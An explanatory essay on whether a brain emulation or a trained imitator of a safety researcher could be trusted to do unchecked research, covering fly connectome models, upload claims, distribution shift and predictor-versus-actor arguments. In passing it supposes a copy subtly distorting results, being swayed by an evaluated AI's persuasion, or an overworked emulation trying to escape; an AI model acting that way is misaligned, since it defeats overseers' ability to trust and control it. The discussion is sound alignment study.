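# Brain emulation and trained imitation as grounds for trusting a copy of a person

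## Two kinds of copy and what it means to trust one

Brain emulation and trained imitation are two proposed ways of making a working copy of a particular person on a computer. An emulation is a computer model that reproduces the components of the person's brain and their interactions, at some chosen level of detail. No emulation of a human exists yet. An imitator is a system that learns from records of the person to produce what they would have written, said or done, by whatever internal process works. Copying a person interests people in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, because a copy of someone trustworthy might be trustworthy too. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists among the motives for the research the hope that AI systems built like human brains would be easier to align with human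 values.

Suppose a laboratory wants a copy of Hannah, a safety researcher, to run long research projects on new AI systems. Her colleagues trust her because she has withdrawn results of her own that turned out to be wrong, and because she is good at finding the flaw in an experiment that everybody else likes. The copy would produce far more analysis than the staff could read. If they could check everything, the copy's character would hardly matter, because they could throw out the bad work. Since they can't, the laboratory has to decide in advance whether to rely on the copy, and on what grounds.

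The copying would have to preserve both Hannah's values, meaning what she cares about, and her judgment, meaning how well she weighs evidence and options in acting on those values. A copy could keep one and lose the other. It might be as committed as she is to reporting an awkward result but fail to notice that the result is awkward, or it might notice at once and say nothing.

### Emulation and simulation

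The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run another's software by reproducing what the other machine does with each instruction. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) applied the term to brains in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They distinguish an emulation, which mimics a system's internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description, from a simulation, which mimics its outward results.

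They also give a stricter version in symbols. Let x(t) be the state of the original system at time t, I its input and O its output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

Here f is the rule that takes the system from one state to the next, and g is the rule that turns a state into behaviour. A second system, with state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. For Hannah, f covers whatever happens in her head between reading a paper and forming a view of it. Her mechanism is this internal process, which turns her situation and memories into behaviour.

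Sandberg and Bostrom see a difficulty with the strict version. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until the two histories no longer match, and even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. They suggest a softer standard, which requires the model's errors to stay smaller than the noise already present in the brain, so that the copy's history is one the original might have had. On Tuesday morning, an emulated Hannah would write a different sentence from the living Hannah, but it would be one that Hannah could have written. Sandberg and Bostrom also leave open which properties the model has to include, a question they call crucial. The answer depends on how much neural detail values and judgment need.

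Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the same distinction and add that an emulation behaves like the original "for the same underlying reasons". They class a language model trained on someone's diary as a simulation, though it can pick up the writer's style and opinions. If the model were asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, they expect it would invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it has none. They expect this because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. This is a thought experiment, and a diary is a weak case for imitation. Hannah's papers, reviews, emails and recorded meetings would hold a great deal more, but they would still be a small sample of what she knows and remembers.

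Zanichelli and colleagues separate whether a model counts as an emulation from its fidelity, which is how closely its predictions match the biological brain. A model could therefore be an emulation and still be a poor likeness. To decide whether a model counts as an emulation, they rate it on criteria that include the accuracy of its wiring, its range of cell types, its capacity to learn and the presence of neuromodulation (the chemical signals that alter how whole circuits respond). They reserve the phrase "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the original's neurons.

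### How each copy is made

To build an emulation, researchers first record the activity of as many neurons as they can while the brain is alive. These recordings later help to set the model's parameters and check its predictions. The next stage is connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software traces every nerve fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect to which and at how many points.

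A connectome can't run as a simulation until somebody adds rules for how its neurons respond to input. In the best-known fly model, published by Philip Shiu and colleagues in 2024, each neuron adds up incoming current, fires on reaching a threshold and resets. The Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука points out in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) ("Can one run a brain from a map of its connections?") that only the wiring and the number of contacts come from the map. A separate program predicted from the images which chemical messenger each synapse uses, and the modellers gave every neuron the same threshold and time constants because nobody can measure these cell by cell. Mineault (2026) adds in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the modellers scaled all the connection strengths by a single number, which they found by trial and error.

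Sandberg and Bostrom argued that emulators need no theory of how a brain produces intelligence, only a complete enough list of its parts and the local rules by which brain states change from moment to moment. The method appeals to Hannah's laboratory because nobody would have to work out what her good judgment consists of before copying it. The fly model shows that the difficult work is instead compiling the parts list and finding the local rules.

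An imitator needs no brain tissue. Its makers would probably begin with a large language model that has already learned from a huge body of general text, and then train it further on Hannah's records. Training works by prediction. At each point in a document the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal parameters θ to reduce

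L(θ) = −Σ log p(next word | words so far; θ)

with the sum running over all the words that Hannah actually wrote. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Hannah once called a control experiment "unconvincing", and that the model gave this word a probability of 5%. The word adds about 3.0 to the sum. If further training lifts the probability to 40%, its share falls to about 0.9. Repeated over millions of words, such adjustments yield a model that often continues a review as she would have. The formula contains nothing about her neurons. It rewards any set of parameters that predicts her words.

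The same method works for movement. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a simulated fruit fly whose body is controlled by a network trained on data from real flies to reproduce how they walk and fly. This network is an imitator of a fly, and a useful comparison for the models built from fly wiring.

With current methods, Hannah could help test whether to trust her imitator, but not her emulation. Connectomics destroys the brain it maps, so she would have to be dead before anyone could build the emulation, and the laboratory could compare it only with whatever it had recorded of her beforehand. Her imitator could exist while she was still at work, so she could argue with it for a year and mark its answers.

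### Inherited trust

A laboratory can come to trust a copy by testing it. It can give the copy problems with known answers, plant errors in papers and count how many the copy finds, and build up a track record, much as it would with a new employee. This kind of trust doesn't depend on anything about Hannah, so even a copy that hardly resembled her could earn it.

Inherited trust is confidence in a copy based on confidence in the original and a reason to think the copy is like the original. To trust a copy of Hannah this way, the laboratory must believe that she deserves trust for this kind of work and that the copy shares whatever makes her deserve it. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the laboratory is 95% sure of the first premise and 90% sure of the second. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 5% plus 10%, or 15%, so the laboratory can be at least 85% sure that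 both are true. Better copying raises only the second figure, so the laboratory would still have a 5% doubt about Hannah even if the copy were perfect.

The two sources of confidence mix in practice. If the laboratory gives Hannah and the copy the same hundred questions and compares the answers, it is testing the copy, but the test supports only the claim that the copy is like her. Trust in the copy's answers still depends on trust in Hannah. A test with planted errors measures the copy's work directly, whether or not Hannah is reliable.

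Relying on tests alone would be simpler and would be enough for some jobs, but not for this one, because tests cover work that somebody can check and the laboratory wants the copy for work that nobody will check. The copy would also immediately face what machine-learning researchers call distribution shift, a difference between the situations on which a system was trained or tested and those it now meets. Hannah's records show her reviewing other people's experiments on the AI systems of her day, with colleagues to talk to. The copy would deal with newer systems, with less company, for months on end.

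People already trust one another in situations where they haven't been tested. Hannah's colleagues expect her to treat next year's problems much as she treated last year's, though nobody has tested her on them. They are relying on something in her that persists from one situation to the next. Whether they can reasonably expect the same of a copy depends on what that something is and whether the copying preserved it.

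### What exists in late 2026

The state of emulation differs enormously from one species to another. The table gives the position that Zanichelli and colleagues described in September 2025.

| Animal | Map of the wiring | Neurons recorded at once in life | Working models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete nervous systems | About half | Simulated worms in simulated bodies, with basic behaviours |
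| Larval zebrafish | Whole brains imaged; tracing and correction under way | About 80% of the brain | Mostly single circuits, such as one for eye movement |
| Fruit fly | Complete brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands | Whole-brain models with simplified neurons |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 120,000 neurons | About a million, roughly 1% of the brain | Detailed patches of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
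| Human | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully corrected | Small samples from patients | Runs near human size, with simplified neurons |

The runs in the last entry tested whether computers could handle a network of that size. They did not contain anyone's wiring, since the human sample amounts to less than a millionth of a brain. Even the worm, which has 302 neurons and whose wiring diagram was first published in 1986, has no model that does well on everything Zanichelli and colleagues look for. No one had recorded more than 90% of the neurons in a brain of any species at once with each neuron distinguishable.

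Most of the brain emulation news in 2026 has been about the fruit fly. On 7 March the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, cleaning its antennae and feeding beside a flickering cloud of neurons. Chief executive Michael Andregg then announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross claimed the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", as quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*.

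Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes what the company had built. The team joined Shiu's brain model to an existing simulated fly body. Virtual sugar or dust switches on the matching sensory neurons. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds, and the program reads the activity of a few chosen neurons that in a real fly carry commands from the brain to the body. The program turns these signals into simple instructions, such as forward, turn, groom or feed, and separate controllers, which learned to walk by imitating real flies, move the legs. The visual activity shown on screen had little influence on what the simulated fly did, and learning, hunger and hormones were largely missing. The team chose some of the links between neurons and movements by hand, and warned against treating the result as proof that wiring alone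 can produce everything a fly does.

So a trained imitator produced the walking, the most lifelike part of the video. *No we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay written within weeks of the release, argues that the video would look much the same if a three-line script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) replaced the brain model. A real fly uses some 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord to turn commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. Andregg told critics that uploading comes in levels. The essay replies that by this definition Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024. Carboncopies, which promotes brain emulation and so has no obvious motive to disparage it, also objected. Its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* asked for agreed definitions and success criteria before anybody makes such claims. The critics seem right that "upload" is the wrong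 word, but the joined-up system is a reasonable first step in engineering, and Eon's technical post described it fairly.

New maps have since narrowed the gap at the nerve cord. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports that a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a map of an adult fly's brain and nerve cord together in *Nature* on 8 June, covering about 160,000 neurons. On 3 September, Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*, presented a similar map of a male fly, made by Google, the HHMI Janelia research campus and partners. Hobbyists soon connected the male map to video games. Mineault concluded in mid-September that nobody has uploaded a fly. He examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and found that most do not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The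 maker of one, in which a fly appears to play the rhythm game Beat Saber, said the system had overlearned a single track and could not play others. This is a small example of distribution shift, which using a real connectome did not prevent.

Eon wants to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. No group appears to have claimed a finished mouse emulation. MIT's McGovern Institute cites researchers' estimates that just mapping the mouse brain as completely as the fly's will take another 10 to 15 years. If that is about right, Eon would have to infer most of the wiring to meet its schedule. The fly episode suggests checking closely how much of such a model comes from the animal and how much from its engineers.

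Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm map and roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 each, Eon's 70 million mouse neurons would cost $7 billion, and a human brain, on the usual count of 86 billion neurons, $8.6 trillion. These totals are rough, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace, which raises the price, while better software keeps lowering it. Storing the images of one human brain would take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, over two thousand times the exabyte needed for a mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues think mapping at this scale is hard but possible in principle. But they expect recording every neuron in a living mammal to stay extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, so modellers would have to infer how neurons behave from how they look, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. They also estimate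 that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

Imitation is much further along than emulation, though the familiar AI assistants are not imitations of any one person. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude first learned to predict text by an enormous number of people, and their makers then trained them further to give the kinds of answer they wanted from an assistant. No single person is the original of an assistant, as Hannah would be of her copy, so any trust in it has to rest on testing or on what people know about its training. An imitator of one person needs further training on that person's records, and the tools for this are in ordinary use. Hannah's laboratory could begin this month, and the results would be as good as her records allow. Emulating her would have to wait, because researchers have not yet finished emulating even the worm.

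## Why sharing mechanism might give stronger assurance

Hannah's laboratory could have an imitator of her long before anyone could emulate her, so a preference for emulation needs a reason. The usual reason is that an emulation would behave as Hannah does because it works the way she does, so it should continue to match her in situations where nobody has compared the two. Part of this reasoning favours emulation, but the rest would support an imitator equally well.

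### The argument in four premises

1. Hannah's good conduct so far comes from a certain mechanism.
2. That mechanism would also produce good conduct in the new situations.
3. The copy runs that mechanism.
4. The copy's situations are of the kind that premises 1 and 2 cover.

If all four are true, the copy will behave well too.

Premise 1 is included because people's good conduct can depend on their surroundings. Suppose Hannah withdrew her faulty results partly because a colleague, Tom, always asks to see the raw data. Tom is then part of what keeps her honest, and a scan of her brain would leave him out. Premise 2 is a prediction about Hannah herself, which the laboratory would need even if it promoted her instead of copying her. Premise 3 is the first to concern copying. Premise 4 covers situations that the copy would face but Hannah never would, such as discovering that it is a copy or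 having a job it can't leave.

The argument for trusting an imitator can't use premise 3, because the imitator's makers trained it only to produce the right outputs. It has to assume instead that the copy's outputs will keep matching Hannah's in situations where nobody has checked. The rest of the argument is unchanged, so the laboratory still has to believe that Hannah would act well in the new situations. Otherwise, a perfect match would only reproduce her mistakes. Doubts about Hannah therefore count against both copies and give no reason to prefer one over the other.

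The remaining comparison is between the emulation's fidelity and the imitator's generalisation. Fidelity is how closely the emulation matches Hannah's brain in the respects that affect behaviour. Generalisation is how well the imitator's match with her behaviour extends to cases outside its training records. The laboratory could be wrong about either. An emulation's builders can't assume premise 3 just because they started from a brain. Eon's virtual fly had a real fly's wiring but almost no learning, hunger or hormones.

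### What each doubt costs

Some invented numbers show how the doubts combine. Take a single decision in the new work, such as whether to report an awkward result. Let p be the chance that Hannah would act well, and let m be the chance that the copy does what she would do in the respects that matter (it needn't choose the same words). When both things happen, the copy acts well. If they are also independent, so that learning about one tells the laboratory nothing about the other, then

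P(copy acts well) ≥ p × m

In the table, p is 0.95 and m takes three values. The last column does not assume independence and subtracts both doubts from 1, as in the earlier estimate of 85%.

| Chance that the copy does what Hannah would do (m) | Least chance that it acts well, if independent | Least chance without assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
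| 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.45 |

Assuming independence makes little difference at these values. If the copy departs from Hannah in the same situations that would defeat her, the true figure is higher than the product. It still can't exceed the smaller of p and m unless the copy also does well when it departs from her.

An emulation does not automatically belong in the top row. Suppose the laboratory sets m at 0.8 for an imitator whose answers Hannah has spent a year correcting, and at 0.5 for an emulation whose builders guessed how most of her neurons behave. The imitator's result is then higher, at 0.76 against 0.475, even though only the emulation contains anything taken from her brain.

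These figures are minimums because a copy that departs from Hannah may still act well. If r is the chance that it does, the full expression is

P(copy acts well) = p × m + r × (1 − m)

The doubtful emulation would need an r above 0.57 to do better than the imitator, even if the imitator acted badly every time it didn't act as Hannah would. Confidence in Hannah doesn't help the laboratory estimate r, because r describes only the occasions when the copy doesn't act as she would. The laboratory could estimate it only by testing the copy.

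Doubt about Hannah also lowers the value of copying her well. With p at 0.95, raising m from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.095 to the minimum. If Hannah had only an even chance of acting well, the same improvement would add 0.05.

So the case for emulation depends on m for work that nobody will check. An emulation and a trained imitator might each agree with Hannah on 98 of 100 test questions, but once the work stops resembling the test, m might be 0.9 for the emulation and 0.8 for the imitator (these numbers are invented too). The argument for sharing mechanism is that m would fall less for the emulation.

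### Why an emulation's match might last

In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) hold that a model which replicates a brain's structure and function can reconstruct behaviours absent from a limited set of data, and that a purely statistical model is inferior. They compare this to weather forecasting, where one forecaster might use a simple statistical model of temperature and rainfall on previous days, and another a detailed simulation of air currents. Both might make similar predictions, but Linssen and Koene expect more detailed mechanistic models to predict better and to work better in situations they weren't fitted to.

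Next year Hannah might read about an AI system unlike any she has seen. This would be a new situation for Hannah as a whole, but it may not be new for a single neuron in her visual cortex or frontal lobe, which would receive the same kinds of electrical and chemical signals it has received all her life. If an emulation has the right connections, and the right rules for how each neuron responds over the range of signals neurons receive, then on this reasoning its builders did not need to foresee the new AI system. An imitator has no such smaller parts copied from Hannah. Its training compared only its whole outputs with hers, so a situation that is new to Hannah may also be one the comparison never covered.

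This seems to me the strongest part of the argument—

though it holds only while the new situation keeps the neurons within the range that the builders modelled. Linssen and Koene add a caution of their own: a model is an idealisation meant for a certain range of uses, and nothing in its construction guarantees useful predictions beyond that range. A detailed simulation with wrong settings can also forecast worse than a crude rule. They offer the advantage of mechanistic models as an expectation and report no experiment that compares an emulation with an imitator. Both work for Carboncopies, and they take the feasibility of brain emulation as an axiom.

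Wyeth (2025) gives the same reason in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. A brain simulation should still behave like the person on new tasks because it uses the same brain for them, apart from changes due to continued learning. Wyeth doubts that large neural networks trained to imitate people would generalise this way by default, partly because predicting a person can be harder than being one. He acknowledges Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's argument that imitation learning is probably safe from the worst outcomes, but notes that Cohen was later more pessimistic about generalisation.

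The imitator's difficulty is common in machine learning. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, argues that many safety failures are cases of wrong behaviour under distribution shift, which is inevitable for any system working in general settings. He also observes that researchers have studied how to detect a shift mostly in standard tasks such as image classification, and less in systems that act on their own. An imitator of Hannah that worked for months would be one of these less-studied systems. Wyeth is still fairly hopeful, and regards generalisation as more an ordinary engineering problem than a philosophical puzzle. A commenter on his post replied that machine learning has struggled with distribution shift for years, with little visible progress.

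The imitator has one advantage here, because Hannah can set it problems unlike anything in her records and mark the answers. This tests generalisation directly, but only on problems someone has thought of.

### Upload sufficiency

Wyeth also makes a bolder claim, about loyalty. He starts from what he calls an existence proof. He counts one agent as aligned with another if it acts on the other's goals. He argues that near-perfect alignment between a less capable agent and a more capable one must be possible, because somebody could scan a person's brain and run the copy faster than the original. He then separates two theses.

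Weak upload sufficiency is the claim that a typical emulation cares "at least a little bit" about its original. Wyeth tests the claim by imagining an emulation that has become so powerful it has no rivals. He thinks it would guard its original, improve her life and refuse to let anyone take her apart for raw materials. He is confident of the claim but doesn't defend it at length, saying he has never seen a solid argument against it.

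Strong upload sufficiency is the claim that near-perfect alignment is achievable. The emulation could even act only to carry out what the original wanted before the upload, with no special concern for itself. Wyeth thinks this is approximately true of some people and false of others.

He sets limits on both. Torture could probably turn almost any emulation against its original, and so could running it 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it went insane. He expects an emulation made from a single scan to drift away from the original's state of mind even if it is treated decently, so that it would have to keep studying her to remember what she wants. He suspects that over a long enough period, strong sufficiency decays into weak sufficiency or something worse.

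Weak sufficiency gives Hannah's laboratory little assurance. It means an emulation would have some goodwill towards Hannah, but the emulation could be fond of her and still subtly distort its results. Strong sufficiency gives more assurance, because if Hannah wanted honest research, an emulation that acted on her wishes would want it too. But this covers only her values, and whether the emulation would notice a flawed experiment depends on whether it has her judgment.

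The evidence for either thesis is thin. Wyeth reports that he wouldn't exploit his own emulation and doesn't think that, as an emulation, he would scheme against his original. He half-seriously practises by not squashing insects. He may well be right, but he is predicting his own behaviour in circumstances nobody has been in, and premise 2 already requires that kind of prediction.

Perfect copying can also create a conflict between the copy and the original. Wyeth calls values indexical when they refer to the particular person who holds them. Hannah may want to be the one who solves a problem, and she wants her own flat and her own evenings. An exact copy would start out wanting the same things, but the flat and the evenings would be Hannah's. Wyeth says an emulation's values need re-centring on the emulation, and he accepts that this can fail for people whose values are highly indexical.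 The laboratory would want to know how indexical Hannah's values are before it scanned her.

### Whether Hannah herself would hold up

Machine-learning systems tend to fail under distribution shift and on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed or searched for to make a system go wrong. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Wei Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar faults. Better copying cannot remove this doubt, because it concerns the person being copied. *Human safety problem*, a wiki page of notes on the subject, quotes a blunter version, in which a human is a badly designed AI, safe only in "having passed certain tests for a very narrow distribution of inputs".

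Hannah has been tested by seminars, deadlines and quarrels over authorship. Her copy might receive a forty-page argument, written by the AI system it is evaluating, that reporting a certain flaw would do more harm than good. She has stood up to pleading colleagues, but never to a system that could draft thousands of pleas and send the best one. A faithful emulation would give way wherever she would. In those cases, the laboratory would be better off with a copy that acted differently from her, but it couldn't ensure in advance that the difference would be an improvement.

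One answer is that people can notice when a situation is strange. Hannah can distrust an argument because it is suspiciously convenient, sleep on it, or show it to Tom. This kind of explicit reasoning has served people reasonably well in laboratories and courtrooms, which are very different from the conditions in which human brains evolved. Hannah's habit of withdrawing her own faulty results suggests that she is good at it. This is a reason for confidence, but a limited one, because clever people also reason their way into cults, and a copy that works alone can't check its arguments with Tom.

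The laboratory could also change the copy's situation. It could give an emulation a familiar virtual office, companionship, regular hours and a veto over strange assignments, so that the argument can rely on a weaker version of premise 4. It could also limit what other AI systems may send to either copy. Every such restriction makes the argument more secure but leaves the copy less useful for its intended work.

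A third possibility is to gather more evidence about the original. Before any copying, Hannah could spend three months working on difficult problems in isolation, believing that nobody would read most of her work, while the laboratory read all of it. She would first have to consent, in general terms, to being deceived. The results would be evidence about both copies, since both depend on how she behaves unobserved.

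Commenters on Wyeth's post raised a related concern about whom to copy. One described a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, and argued that a system perfectly aligned with him would be as dangerous as a rogue AI. Wyeth replied that he would emulate more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the decent majority could band together and enforce norms, much as people do now. Another commenter worried that power corrupts. This is harder for the laboratory to dismiss, because careful vetting could exclude the chief executive but might pass someone who behaves well only while they have little power. Hannah has never had the power to settle a question alone and unobserved, and the job would give her copy that power.

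Working conditions also matter, and they may differ between the two copies. Wyeth grants that an emulation forced to work constantly without reward might try to escape and take back its original's life. Long research projects for a laboratory that reads little of the output are uncomfortably close to that. An imitator that receives documents and returns reviews may get inputs much more like the ones in Hannah's records. The two arguments have the same fourth premise, but it could be harder to satisfy for an emulation, which also needs a body or some substitute and a place to be.

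### Emulations compared with purpose-built AI

Even if an emulation deserved more trust than an imitator, the laboratory might do better with an ordinary AI system than with either. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, argues that humans aren't obviously as trustworthy as AI systems, and that it is even less obvious that a perfect emulation would stay trustworthy in the extremely unusual circumstances it would encounter. The memo adds that researchers can see far more of what happens inside language models and will have put much more effort into designing, aligning and testing them. For a mind with known limits, it recommends building the limits in deliberately instead of hoping to inherit them from a brain.

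The first two points apply Dai's worry to emulations. The claim about visibility is new, but it treats access and understanding as the same thing. An emulation is software, so researchers could stop it, read the state of any simulated neuron, change that state and rerun the same minute. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* presents this as the special attraction of brain emulation, which is biologically realistic but can be manipulated like any computer model. In terms of access, then, language models are easier to inspect than living people, but not clearly easier than emulations.

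The memo is probably right, for now, that an imitator built from a language model would be easier to understand than an emulation of the same person. Researchers already have language models to study, and the imitator would benefit from the existing inspection methods straight away. Nobody yet has a human emulation to study. Even a complete readout of every neuron and of the 170 trillion synapses that the memo counts in a human brain would be of little help to someone who couldn't tell which of them mattered to a decision about an awkward result.

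Emulations have a different advantage, because people have long experience of how other people fail. Managers know about tiredness, vanity and loneliness, and they have remedies such as audits, holidays and second signatures. If Hannah's emulation works by the same mechanism as she does, those remedies should still work on it. A purpose-built AI system may fail in ways that no manager has seen. But this advantage depends on the emulation being accurate. According to the memo, an inaccurate one might turn out to be effectively drunk or insane.

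Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the laboratory gives a purpose-built system a 0.8 chance of acting well in the new work. With p at 0.95, an emulation would need a match above about 0.84 for confidence in Hannah alone to put it ahead. The 0.8 would itself be hard to justify, because trusting the purpose-built system, like trusting the imitator, requires assuming that its good conduct under testing will continue afterwards. If Plaut is right that distribution shift is unavoidable, the laboratory can't settle whether it will by adding more tests of the same kind.

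Testing an emulation would also be expensive. The memo estimates that one human emulation would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips and cost about $40,000 an hour to run. At that rate, watching an emulated Hannah work for a 2,000-hour year at normal human speed would cost $80 million. The estimate is rough, and according to the memo, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed calculations. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the laboratory could afford far less testing of an emulation than of an imitator, and would have to rely more on the claim that the emulation shares Hannah's mechanism.

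## Predicting a person and being that person

An imitator of Hannah would be trained only to give high probability to the words she wrote. Her laboratory hopes that a system that gets very good at this will also pick up her values and judgment. People have long disputed whether language models learn such things from prediction, and the best-known statement of the doubt is a short post from 2023.

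### The actress

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) points out that predicting a text can take far more ability than producing it. (GPTs are the language models behind ChatGPT.) He was answering people who thought that a model trained on human text could never become more capable than the humans who wrote it. For example, a web page might list the product of two large prime numbers and then the primes. Its author only had to multiply, but a model that reads from left to right would have to factor the product to predict what comes next. Similarly, a scientist writing a results section only had to look at the measurements, but the model would have to predict them.

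People can spend hours or days writing a passage, but a model must predict each word of it in a fixed and fairly small number of steps. Hannah might reread a paper all weekend before calling its control experiment unconvincing, while a model imitating her has to assign a probability to "unconvincing" in a fraction of a second.

Yudkowsky concludes that predicting human text is a harder task than being a human, and a different one, so it would be surprising if a model trained for it ended up thinking as humans do. He compares the model to an actress. An actress who knew Hannah well enough could predict her mistakes and reproduce them on stage without necessarily being prone to them herself.

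Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a fuller version in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their later book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An actress learns to predict each drunk in a bar without getting drunk herself. If somebody kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would keep her sober, because being drunk might make her confuse one person with another. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider the reply that people predict anger partly by letting themselves feel some of it. They argue that this works between people because all people have the same basic kind of brain, so one person can use her own as a template for another's, but a language model begins with no such template. They expect that even a model trained only on humanity's kind remarks would give a moving performance of kindness without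 being kind.

Yudkowsky's examples show that performance on the prediction task can keep improving past human ability. They are weaker evidence about how a model of limited size will approach the task, since a model that can't factor large numbers loses some accuracy there and improves elsewhere. A later reviewer of Yudkowsky's post complained that its title is a claim about what the models are, while its argument supports only a claim about what their training rewards. The reviewer added that being human has no ceiling either, because more intelligent people do it better. If the conclusion is that models think differently from people, the relevant fact is that their task is different, however difficult it is.

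Drunkenness is also a convenient example because it makes anyone worse at careful work, including prediction, whereas honesty doesn't. If Hannah's readiness to say awkward things were present in her imitator, it wouldn't spoil predictions of Hannah, though it could spoil predictions of other people. A language model has learned to predict millions of other people before it is trained on her records, so the comparison with an actress fits the underlying model better than a system that only has to imitate Hannah. The comparison is a good warning against inferring that an imitator shares Hannah's values because it produces her lines. But it gives no reason to think that whatever produces the lines has contrary values, or any values at all, since nobody has shown that a predictor has a life apart from its role, as an actress does.

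### A source with two states

A small example shows how predicting something can differ from being it. Suppose a source is always in one of two hidden states and emits a 0 or a 1 at each step.

- In state A it emits 0, then stays in A or moves to B with equal chance.
- In state B it emits 0 and stays in B, or emits 1 and returns to A, with equal chance.

This could be a caricature of Hannah in a long meeting. In state A she has no objection. In state B she has one but hasn't voiced it. A 1 means she voices the objection and returns to state A. The others in the room hear only her silences and objections.

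The source has to hold just one bit, which records its current state. An observer who wants to make the best possible predictions has more to keep track of. Right after a 1, the source is certainly in A. Suppose it then emits n zeros. It can still be in A only if it stayed there every time, which has probability (1/2)ⁿ. To be in B, it must have moved there at one of the n steps, and each of those n histories also has probability (1/2)ⁿ. Dividing by the total gives the observer's beliefs:

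P(A | n zeros) = 1/(n+1),  P(B | n zeros) = n/(n+1)

The source emits a 1 half the time when it is in B and never when it is in A, so

P(next symbol is 1 | n zeros) = n / (2(n+1))

| Zeros since the last 1 | Belief that the source is in A | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 9/20 |
| 99 | 1/100 | 99/200 |

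Each value of n gives a different probability, so a perfect predictor needs a separate internal state for each one. Because a run of zeros can be any length, the predictor needs infinitely many states, even though the source has only two.

The predictor can also generate symbols, by drawing each one at random with the probability it has calculated and adding the result to its history. After a 1, it produces the run 0, 0, 1 with probability 1 × 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4. The source can produce this run in two ways, by moving to B at the first step or at the second, and each has probability 1/8, so the total is also 1/4. The probabilities match exactly for every sequence, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its symbols given the earlier ones, and the predictor calculates all of those correctly. No test of the symbols alone could therefore distinguish the predictor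 from the source.

Their internal states still differ. At any moment the source either has an unspoken objection or doesn't, while the predictor only has a count of zeros. After nine quiet steps, the predictor assigns a 90% probability to the source having an unspoken objection, but has no objection itself. The example therefore proves part of Yudkowsky's claim, that a copy can behave exactly like the original without ever being in the original's states.

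But the gap is much smaller than "unboundedly many" suggests. Only about 2% of runs (10 in 512) reach nine zeros, so a predictor that stopped counting at nine would seldom be wrong, and never by more than 0.05. Averaged over a long stretch of output, the count carries about 2.7 bits, compared with one bit for the source. Prediction is harder than generation here, but a predictor that stops counting at nine does nearly as well as one that keeps the full count. Nobody knows the corresponding figures for a person.

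The predictor and the source would stop matching if somebody interfered. Suppose Tom whispers a doubt in Hannah's ear, which puts the source directly into state B. The source then has an even chance of emitting a 1 at the next step. A predictor without the whisper in its input would keep counting as before. Even with that input, it would need to have learned from earlier examples what whispers do. The perfect match held only under the conditions that the predictor's probabilities described. This is the simplest form of the imitator's problem with distribution shift.

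### Beliefs inside real networks

A trained network might work nothing like this ideal observer. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked inside some small transformers, the type of network that today's language models use. For each position in a text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to these numbers. They checked whether this list contains the observer's belief, meaning the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far.

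They calculate the correct belief with a general version of the rule in the two-state example. Let η be the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the table of chances that the source emits symbol x while moving from one given state to another. After the observer sees x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

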